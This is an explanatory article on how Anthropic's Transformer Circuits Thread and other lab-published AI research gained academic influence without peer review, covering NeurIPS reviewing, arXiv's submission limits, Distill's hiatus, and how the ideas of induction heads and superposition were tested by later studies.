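# How AI labs' self-published research gained scientific influence without peer review

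## What are lab research threads, and how do they differ from peer-reviewed papers?

A lab post is research that an AI company publishes on its own website or team blog. Posts range from a few paragraphs to a hundred pages. A research thread is a series of posts on one line of work. The best known is the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has since 2021 published studies of how language models work internally. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety research on their own pages. Many of these posts never went through peer review, in which independent researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, but university researchers still cite them and build on them.

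Much of this work uses a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A neuron is a unit in a layer that combines many incoming numbers into one. Activations are the numbers that all these parts produce while the model processes a particular text.

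One example of a short post is a note by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active "features" that a person can try to interpret. Normally the autoencoder does this for every token separately, so even a short conversation yields thousands of features or more. Der, Kamath and Thompson instead averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained the autoencoder on those averages.

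In one example, the AI assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual token-by-token features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers in number puzzles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the averaged features were worse at singling out one turn from ten, scoring 74% against 95% for the token-by-token features. But the judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of the turn. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and links to a longer write-up.

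### How a conference paper gains standing

Machine learning relies mostly on conference papers, whereas most sciences rely on journal articles. The main venues are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), along with the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for work on language. Authors submit a paper, usually two to four reviewers judge it, and the conference accepts or rejects it. Other researchers then cite it or ignore it.

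NeurIPS describes its peer review process in its 2026 main track handbook. Authors upload an anonymized PDF with at most nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. Reviewers score it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. Authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but may not revise the paper at this stage. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then recommends a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair. If the paper is accepted, NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion without the reviewers' names. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the full paper deadline for May 6 and decisions for September 24, about 20 weeks later.

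Researchers can also submit papers all year round to journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting, far fewer than the 5,290 papers its main track accepted in 2025.

### arXiv and the lab's own website

Many researchers post their work on arXiv instead of waiting 20 weeks to share it. arXiv is a free server that started in 1991 for physicists and now carries much of computer science. A paper there is a preprint, whether or not it later goes through review. Before a submission goes up, volunteer moderators check that it is original research in proper scholarly form and in the right category. They can reject it, but they do not referee it or give the authors feedback. Authors also get a public date for their claim, and according to arXiv's help page *Availability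 of submissions*, nobody can back-date an identifier.

Researchers can post a preprint and still submit the paper to a conference. NeurIPS lets authors post under their own names while the anonymous version is under review, and tells reviewers not to try to find out who wrote it. It warns only that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission may break the rules. Anonymity therefore depends partly on trust, and it is hard to maintain when much of the field has already seen the paper on a famous company's website.

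The company decides what to publish on that website, when, and in what form, without needing approval from anyone outside. It can use interactive figures, ignore page limits, or publish a result too small to be worth writing up as a paper.

| | Reviewed venue | arXiv | Lab's own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who filters? | Area chairs and program chairs; about a quarter of papers get into NeurIPS | Volunteer moderators, for form, topic and basic scholarly interest | The company |
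| Who checks the content? | Usually two to four anonymous outside reviewers | Nobody in any depth before posting; readers afterwards | Colleagues, and outsiders if the authors ask them; readers afterwards |
| How fast? | About 20 weeks to a decision at NeurIPS 2026 | Usually days, sometimes weeks | Whenever the company is ready |
| What format? | PDF in a fixed template, nine pages plus appendices | A self-contained paper of any length | Anything a web page can hold |
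| Are later corrections visible? | Authors can make minor changes for a short time after the conference; later corrections usually appear elsewhere | Yes: new versions carry a number and date, and old ones stay up | Only if the company marks them |
| What academic credit? | A publication, which counts for degrees, hiring and promotion | A citable, dated claim; weaker as a credential | Citations, if other researchers choose to give them |

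Lab research threads, preprints and peer-reviewed papers overlap a good deal in practice. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) appeared only on the company's thread, while its *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also appeared on arXiv. OpenAI released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) on its own site and on arXiv, and ICML accepted it the next year. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its report on the reasoning model R1 to arXiv in January 2025, and *Nature* published a reviewed version that September, after other groups had spent months trying to reproduce and extend the work. So "unreviewed" often describes a paper at a certain date, and that date matters for claims about influence, because any influence a paper had before it was reviewed did not come from the review.

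### The reviewed and preprint routes in 2026

Both of the older routes are under strain. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The main track accepted 24.52% of the 2025 papers, about the usual share. Reviewing them took 20,518 reviewers, and the chairs wrote that recruiting so many makes it more likely that a paper goes to inexperienced reviewers, which makes the process noisier. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then keeping quiet or criticizing the paper in private. AI adds complications too. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which reviewers may use an approved language model on some papers and none on others, and it required that papers in its position paper track be substantially human-written.

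arXiv has grown even faster of late. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the server's totals for three Septembers: 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The most recent of those months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. From October 1, 2026, each submitter may send in two papers per calendar month and have three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

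Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, says moderators have been seeing "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the site that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Growth is steepest in AI. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who opposes the limit, says that arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives a sixfold rise for all of computer science, but this is hard to reconcile with arXiv's totals. Computer science already made up over a third of arXiv in 2024, and six times that would exceed everything the server received in September 2026.

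The limit follows a year of other restrictions. In late 2025 arXiv, which normally posts papers before peer review, stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed it. The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers were unaffected. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, as an academic email address is no longer enough. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, for which arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026).

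Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that October, the first month under the limit, still set a record of 42,152 submissions. One month is little evidence, and a limit on each submitter cannot stop more people from submitting. Because the limit applies to the person who submits and not to every author, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Avasthi objects that rejected submissions count toward the limit of two, and that the pace at which research can enter the record now depends on volunteers' spare time. This should matter little to a big AI company, because it has plenty of employees who can each submit a paper, and its own website has no limit.

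### Legibility and the four jobs of peer review

Whether other researchers take up a piece of work depends partly on how easily people outside the group can recognize it as a contribution, judge it and build on it. The conference format helps with this because reviewers know where to look for the claim, the comparison with earlier methods and the limitations. At NeurIPS, authors also choose a label for the kind of contribution they are making, such as theory or negative results. A lab post may explain its idea much better to a newcomer but still leave a reviewer unsure exactly what the claim is.

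The note on averaged activations is fairly easy for specialists to judge because it compares the new method with the usual one, using a published set of conversations and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The same note about a model that only Anthropic can inspect would be harder to judge, however clear the writing. Work that is easy to judge can still be wrong, including a tidy paper in the standard template.

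Peer review serves several purposes, and four of them are worth considering separately because a lab post that skips review might achieve one by other means but not another.

A paper can be accepted at NeurIPS without any reviewer having worked through every proof, even though finding errors is what most people first associate with peer review. Reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the descriptions of levels 1, 2 and 3 all include the statement that the math and other details "were not carefully checked". Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material, and the conference encourages but does not always require authors to submit code.

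Peer review also helps readers choose what to read. Nobody can read 21,575 submissions, or 42,152 preprints in a month, so readers benefit when someone narrows the pile, even if the selectors catch no mistakes. Selection is also the part of peer review that a well-known name could most easily replace. A researcher who follows three or four labs has a short reading list without a program committee, and this shortcut becomes more tempting as arXiv takes in more papers.

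Peer review also certifies work. A hiring committee, or a scientist from another field, can take "Accepted at NeurIPS" as a sign that qualified people thought the work good enough, without having to judge it themselves. The label simplifies a more complicated process. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs rejected some highly rated papers because area chairs had found serious problems that the reviewers missed, and accepted others because an area chair argued for them. Experiments have also found a fair amount of chance in such decisions. Even so, approval from outsiders is a different kind of endorsement from a company's decision to publish its own employees' work.

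Peer review is also meant to make authors credit earlier work. Reviewers score originality, and NeurIPS requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced theirs. For the 2026 conference, it generally excused authors from beating work that appeared online after March 1, but still expected them to cite it. Its rules treat arXiv papers and published ones alike, do not mention company web pages, and leave finer judgments, including how to date a publication, to the area chair. An author who leaves out a rival's earlier result therefore runs some risk that a reviewer will know of it and hold the paper back until the citation is added. Nobody outside a company can hold back a post on its own site, so a researcher whose work goes unmentioned can only complain after the post is up.

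## Why did AI labs start publishing research on their own websites?

The best-documented case is Anthropic, whose research thread grew out of a peer-reviewed web journal called Distill. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit Y Combinator Research backed the journal when it launched in 2017. Chris Olah, then a researcher at Google Brain, was one of its two founding editors. He took Distill's way of publishing with him to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which he helped found in 2021.

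### A journal for interactive articles

In *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) announced the new journal and complained that most other journals were stuck in the early 1900s. Distill articles were web pages where readers could, ideally, change a model and watch what happened. One of the first let them experiment with a network that generates handwriting. The journal was otherwise conventional. Nielsen, who sat on its steering committee, pointed out that it had an ISSN, the standard serial number for journals, and that Google Scholar would list its articles, which would help authors get academic credit.

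Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* explained that researchers who built an interactive explanation or a new kind of visualization often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy" paper about it. Distill's founders hoped that universities would count such work as a contribution if a real journal published it.

A little over a year after its launch, Distill had published 12 papers and attracted over a million readers, with an average of 23 citations per paper, by its editors' count (Distill, 2018). That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals, although the editors admitted that this is easier for a journal that publishes so little. Reviewing took place on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could follow the exchanges between reviewers and authors.

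The volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with the diagrams and writing of a single article, and then had to decide whether to accept it. Because the field was so small, they often knew the authors and had to find someone independent to take over. They also worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back early results.

### OpenAI's Circuits thread

In March 2020, Distill tried a looser format for early results with a series called the Circuits thread. Olah, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and other OpenAI researchers began the series with *Zoom In* (2020). They studied circuits, which are sets of connected neurons that together do an identifiable job, such as detecting curves. They worked on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine one by one. Olah called the approach "mechanistic interpretability",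 now the usual name for research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations.

Distill called a single circuit "a small and unusual topic for a paper", so its Circuits thread consisted of short articles, nine by the time it ended in April 2021. The thread also had room for critical commentary by experts in neighboring fields and an open chat channel. Anyone could suggest an article. Those who had written earlier articles decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill described the contents as early exploratory research and planned to try two such threads before judging the format, which it conceded might be terrible.

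So even inside the journal, the authors had already taken over much of the editors' job. The thread was also a noticeable part of Distill's output. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists only 13 papers for the year, several of them from the thread. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two academic researchers, calls the thread "a series of blogposts". That fairly describes how it worked, but every article had appeared in a registered journal with a permanent identifier, which had evidently made little impression.

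### Why the editors gave up on the journal

On July 2, the journal's closing editorial, *Distill Hiatus* by the editorial team of Distill (2021), announced a one-year break that might become indefinite, and it has. Olah drafted the editorial with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

Distill's editors had founded it on the theory that authors would produce more interactive articles if a journal gave them credit. They now thought the theory was wrong, because open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones were not swayed by the journal's label. They also thought the main obstacle for authors was the great effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills the articles required, rather than a lack of credit. The editors offered this as their impression and gave no figures. The 2018 citation average doesn't show whether the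 journal helped, because good articles might have earned the same citations on any website.

Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their work. The editors had put more than 50 hours into some of the early articles, and their advice often came after the author had settled the basic plan. They then had to accept or reject work they had been championing. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have made it hard for them to decide on the paper independently.

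A harsher criticism was that Distill served to promote its own editors. The editors agreed that they had written a good share of the articles, but replied that few people had the interest and skills for this kind of work, and that there were probably many happy readers for every critic. Distill could have an editor at arm's length decide whether to publish these articles, but that had not stopped the criticism, and the editors had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. They concluded that a structure that made useful work look corrupt was probably a bad one.

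This argument is only partly convincing. Self-publication removes the appearance of corruption only because nobody expects a company's website to be independent, and readers get the same articles without an editor who works independently of the company.

The editors still saw benefits in journal peer review. Besides catching errors and narrowing down what to read, it can give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere and push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. Anonymous reviewing may also make the process fairer.

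But Distill's editors doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits, given the burden reviewing places on everyone involved. They argued that for every paper whose errors could harm the public, there are thousands that only a few specialists will read, and journals ask those same specialists to review them. The editors preferred to focus reviewing on important or controversial papers. Distill had published discussions of disputed work, and in their experience, reviewers put in orders of magnitude more effort when they thought a paper mattered and knew that others would see their comments.

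The editors also noted that journal reviewers are often overworked and have no particular reason to hurry, whereas an author who asks colleagues for comments has good reason to get them quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help somebody they know. They thought most papers would probably be self-published in the future, perhaps with some form of review that did not depend on a publisher, and expected journals to keep an important role in only a few cases.

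This argument works best for authors who already have good colleagues. A researcher at a big AI company can ask several specialists at work, while a student at a small university may not know any. The editors had listed feedback for junior researchers as a benefit of peer review and said they wanted to find better ways to provide it, but they proposed none. Private comments also do little for readers, who usually cannot see what the colleagues objected to or whether the author listened. Olah also had a stake in the question, because he was by then at Anthropic, which began publishing this way five months later.

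Exhaustion probably affected the timing as much as any theory of publishing did. Several volunteers had burned out, and reviews had become about as slow as an ordinary journal's. The editors also feared that continuing half-heartedly might discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Distill had also given co-authors from different institutions a place to publish that didn't belong to any of those institutions. arXiv could do the same, but Distill's editors noted that it supported only PDFs. They recommended building a separate website for a paper, as the AI researcher David Ha had done for *World Models*.

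Anthropic took the advice in December 2021. In the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team wrote, "Previously we would have submitted to Distill", but with the journal on hiatus, they would follow Ha and simply make a website. They gave it its own domain, separate from the company's main site, and said it might one day include collaborations with other institutions.

Most of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread would have been familiar to regular Distill readers. The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had interactive diagrams, long appendices and a detailed account of who contributed what. Its suggested citation puts the thread's name where a journal's name would go. Alongside it, Anthropic posted exercises, videos and some of its software, and labeled items as a "paper" or a "note". Before publication, the authors asked researchers at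 other institutions for comments. They later added a summary of follow-up research and a correction to one diagram, which a bug in their software had distorted.

There was no longer an outside editor or an open call for articles. Anthropic's researchers can still invite criticism and publish it next to the paper, but they choose whom to ask.

### Circuits Updates

Anthropic soon used the thread for much smaller pieces of work as well. In *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team asked viewers to treat its recordings like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warned that errors were "very possible". *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, the first issue of its series, contained notes on research in progress and minor points that the team was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The team asked readers to treat these notes like results shared at a lab meeting, and it still includes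 that request in the updates.

The notes could be frank. In the first issue, the team admitted that it did not really know what a "feature" is, although its research program depended on the idea. That admission would be hard to turn into a conference paper, but anyone working on the same problem would want to know about it. The team also listed new comments on its earlier papers, some by people who had reviewed drafts, and recommended work by other groups.

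Anthropic had published a dozen issues of the series by April 2025 and was still publishing it in 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic feed of the site, carried issues from May and June of that year and a full paper in July.

The request to treat a post like a talk at a lab meeting works only if readers cooperate. At a real lab meeting, people can ask the speaker how much to trust a result, and there is usually nothing to cite afterwards. A web page stays up, and other groups can act on it immediately. In April 2024, for example, Anthropic described how it was training its sparse autoencoders, including the default settings, and said that it had not tested every decision separately. Another group could copy those settings the same day, even if it ignored the warning.

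### Speed, scope and the worry about capabilities

Distill's editors saw speed as one advantage of self-publication, and Anthropic used it to release four long papers between December 2021 and September 2022. These included studies of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, and of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Speed explains why a lab would skip peer review, but not why it would use its own website, since arXiv would have been nearly as fast. Interactive diagrams and short, unfinished notes are better reasons for wanting a website.

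The intended readers were already online. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 people shared most mechanistic interpretability research on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong, where many users worry about the dangers of advanced AI. They rarely put it on arXiv or submitted it to an academic venue. Many had come from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them might help.

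Some labs had a reason not to publish at all, because understanding a model better may also help people build a more capable one. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed this problem in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Their discussion was partly prompted by H3, a new language model design. According to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, people on Twitter feared that H3 was a capabilities advance that came from interpretability research.

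Hobbhahn and Chan, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as an example of opposition to publishing, held a milder position. They thought there was no general answer to whether research should be published. They recommended that researchers first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small number of trusted people and organizations, and publish the rest widely. They also considered the field especially suited to traditional academic venues, because it is less speculative than other AI safety work. So far, they wrote, research that interpreted particular networks had led to very few gains in capabilities, though this could change as the methods improved.

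*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* includes the argument that most good interpretability research should not be published. When Hobbhahn and Chan asked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for his opinion, he said that ideally a large research community would share its results internally but not with the wider world. One commenter called the Transformer Circuits work great but expected that it had been "pretty harmful to publish".

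That worry cannot explain why Anthropic chose a website, since people building more capable models can read a web page as easily as a conference paper, but it may have affected what the company withheld. In a forum comment, Olah wrote that Anthropic did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". The company weighed each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. Olah declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic considered safe to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how much research it withheld under this policy.

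### Commercial motives

Some critics suspect that business interests shape the research too. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the company improve its models. Another thought it more likely that the team chose its own research directions. The first then said this pressure was probably not the main one, but still expected it to be substantial. Neither offered inside evidence. Even if the guess is right, it helps explain why Anthropic pays for the research more than where it publishes the results.

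There is better evidence that recruitment was a motive. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its own team had 17 people, ten of them hired in 2023, and it planned to grow substantially. Anthropic put this notice, with an invitation to apply, before the research notes. A website that many of these rare specialists already read is useful to a company that needs to hire them. Anthropic also linked to the issue from its corporate site, in *Circuits Updates April 2024* (2024), where the research could help the company's public image.

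The job notice appeared more than two years after the thread began, so it is weak evidence about the original motive. Conference papers also attract job applicants, and publishing can hurt a lab commercially because competitors can use the methods for free. The researchers' own explanation fits the sequence of events better than recruitment does. They had run a journal, grown tired of it, argued for self-publication and then self-published. However, they have a stake in the matter, and their explanation covers only the choice of where to publish. Help with hiring may well have influenced Anthropic's separate decision to keep funding the work.

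## How did induction heads and superposition pass from lab posts into academic research?

Anthropic published both ideas on its Transformer Circuits Thread within nine months, without peer review. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described induction heads in very small models. In March 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that the same heads might explain most of what large models learn from their prompts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed a theory of superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions. The induction heads paper appeared on arXiv in September 2022, six months after the web version.

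### How an induction head works

A text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" is likely to do so again, so "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A turns up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data.

One attention head cannot do this alone. A head picks the tokens it draws on by comparing a "query", computed from the current token's activations, with a "key" for each earlier token. In a one-layer model, B's key depends on B itself, and nothing in it indicates that A came just before. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models solve the problem with a pair of heads:

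1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it adds a record of A to B's activations.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes B's key from that record. When A appears again, its query matches this key, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into its output, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

If A has not appeared before, the head attends to the very first token of the text and does almost nothing.

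The models in this study had attention heads but no MLPs, the layers of neurons that make up much of a normal language model. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness of their work, but it let them multiply out the weights and trace every path from input to output. In the two-layer model they examined, only one first-layer head fed the second layer to any significant degree, and it attended mainly to the previous token. They also gave the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right earlier token, even though knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence.

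### A large claim with its weak points marked

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of "in-context learning" these heads explain. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues used it more broadly, for a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by comparing a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th.

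"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, with one training run each and snapshots saved during training. Most were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Loss was lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At a gap of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training curve.

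After the change, a model given the opening of *Harry Potter* predicted the end of "the Dursleys" much better. But it did worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", which fits the explanation.

Because a coincidence in timing is weak evidence, Olsson and colleagues offered five more arguments. They altered some models so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's, a step that the first head normally performs. One-layer models then showed the abrupt change too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time from the small models, a procedure called ablation. Removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, and in the attention-only models these heads seemed to account for almost all of it.

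The other three arguments were more speculative. Some induction heads in a 40-layer model also performed more abstract tasks, such as matching words across English, French and German. The known mechanism could plausibly extend to these tasks by matching similar tokens instead of identical ones. And large and small models gave similar results on every measurement, so the simplest guess was that they worked the same way.

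The paper includes a table that grades the best evidence for each version of the claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, and at most 15 snapshots of each. They also noted that the abrupt change might instead occur when a model learns to combine layers in general, so that induction heads and other mechanisms appear together and both contribute to it.

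A conference reviewer might well have asked for the missing ablations before accepting the paper. The researchers published without them, partly so that others could build on the results and partly to encourage people to report inconclusive evidence. Outsiders could see from the paper's table which experiment to run next.

### What university researchers confirmed and narrowed

Academic researchers soon tested larger models. At the ACL conference in 2023, Hritik Bansal and colleagues presented a peer-reviewed study of an open model with 66 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest model Anthropic had tested. That study and one by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova in 2024 found that removing induction heads clearly hurt few-shot learning, which is what "in-context learning" more commonly means. Anthropic's result therefore seemed to hold in that sense too.

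Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a confound in this evidence. Other researchers had discovered function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding that output to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Yin and Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two types of head in 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top heads of each type were mostly different, but each type scored fairly high on the other's test. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

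When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy barely fell. In models with over a billion parameters, it fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

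Anthropic's measurements held up, but they did not support the broader conclusion that many readers had drawn. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings and called their evidence for large models preliminary. Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt still described induction heads as "the prevailing view" of how few-shot learning works. The hypothesis had apparently reached more researchers than its caveats had. ICML accepted Yin and Steinhardt's paper in 2025, so here a reviewed paper corrected the field's reading of an unreviewed one.

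*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three newer models, including one that gains layers during training and one that runs its layers in a loop. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, while induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculated that models need the simpler mechanism to learn the more complex one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. This removed most of the reward for learning to copy, and the model's accuracy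 at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model.

The copying-deprived model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model has to produce "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. It learned these tasks without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues had considered pivotal. To check that its weaker copying was not simply due to training on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens ignored at random, and it copied almost as well as the normal model.

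This is good evidence against the idea that in-context learning in general depends on the abrupt change. The model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result does not show that they are unnecessary. The main comparison also uses only one run of each kind, although two further runs and a larger pair of models supplement it.

Induction heads have remained as important as Anthropic said for tasks that depend on repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial language of token sequences that models had to learn from the prompt. With their induction heads removed, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads made little difference to any of the models.

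*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with very high induction scores in all eight small open models it tested. Removing the top-scoring head reduced in-context copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Olsson and colleagues had warned that ablating heads in models with MLPs might not give the full picture because of this kind of interaction.

Researchers have also begun to take induction heads into account when designing models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) presents models with a built-in component for copying. In a test at 1.7 billion parameters, the models with this component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. That makes sense if models usually learn to copy by forming induction heads, since a model with built-in copying has less need to form them.

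Theorists have also studied induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich simplified the model and the task until they could prove how an induction head develops. Training stays within 19 of the model's many possible directions of change, and in their experiments three of these accounted for the head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length. The proof explains the sudden arrival of induction heads only in this simplified setting, but it gives the lab's observation a mathematical form that others can extend.

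### How superposition works

Superposition is a hypothesis about why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. These neurons, called polysemantic, make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that polysemantic neurons occur because a network has more features to represent than it has neurons.

A network's activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, and each number is one dimension. If the network represents each feature as a direction, and all the directions are at right angles, it can store only as many features as the layer has dimensions. In superposition, it stores more by letting the directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

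To see when this is worthwhile, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features and then restore it:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the original list and x' the network's reconstruction. The matrix W squeezes x into fewer dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result again. The network also learns b, a constant for each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the loss

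L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

over all features and all training examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A mistake on an important feature therefore costs more.

The result depends mainly on sparsity, or how often a feature is zero. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more than two, however sparse the features were.

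*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why with the smallest case, a network with one dimension and two equally important features. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores them in opposite directions, its single number is x₁ − x₂. That number is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. With a ReLU for each direction, the network can restore all three cases perfectly.

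Superposition fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each. This happens with probability p², where p is the probability that each feature is present, and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with superposition and 0.05 without it. The advantage shrinks as the features become more common and disappears at p = 0.5.

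The exact crossover depends on what the network can output for the feature it drops. Shi and colleagues point out that it could output the feature's average value instead of 0. That lowers the loss to p(1 − p), so if nothing else changes, superposition stops being better at p = 1/3. For rare features, superposition has a large advantage either way.

Without the ReLU, a linear readout of x₁ − x₂ can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, no matter how rare they are. With the ReLU, the share is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. In larger toy models, the ReLU also removes interference that pushes an absent feature below zero, so this interference does no harm as long as only one feature is active.

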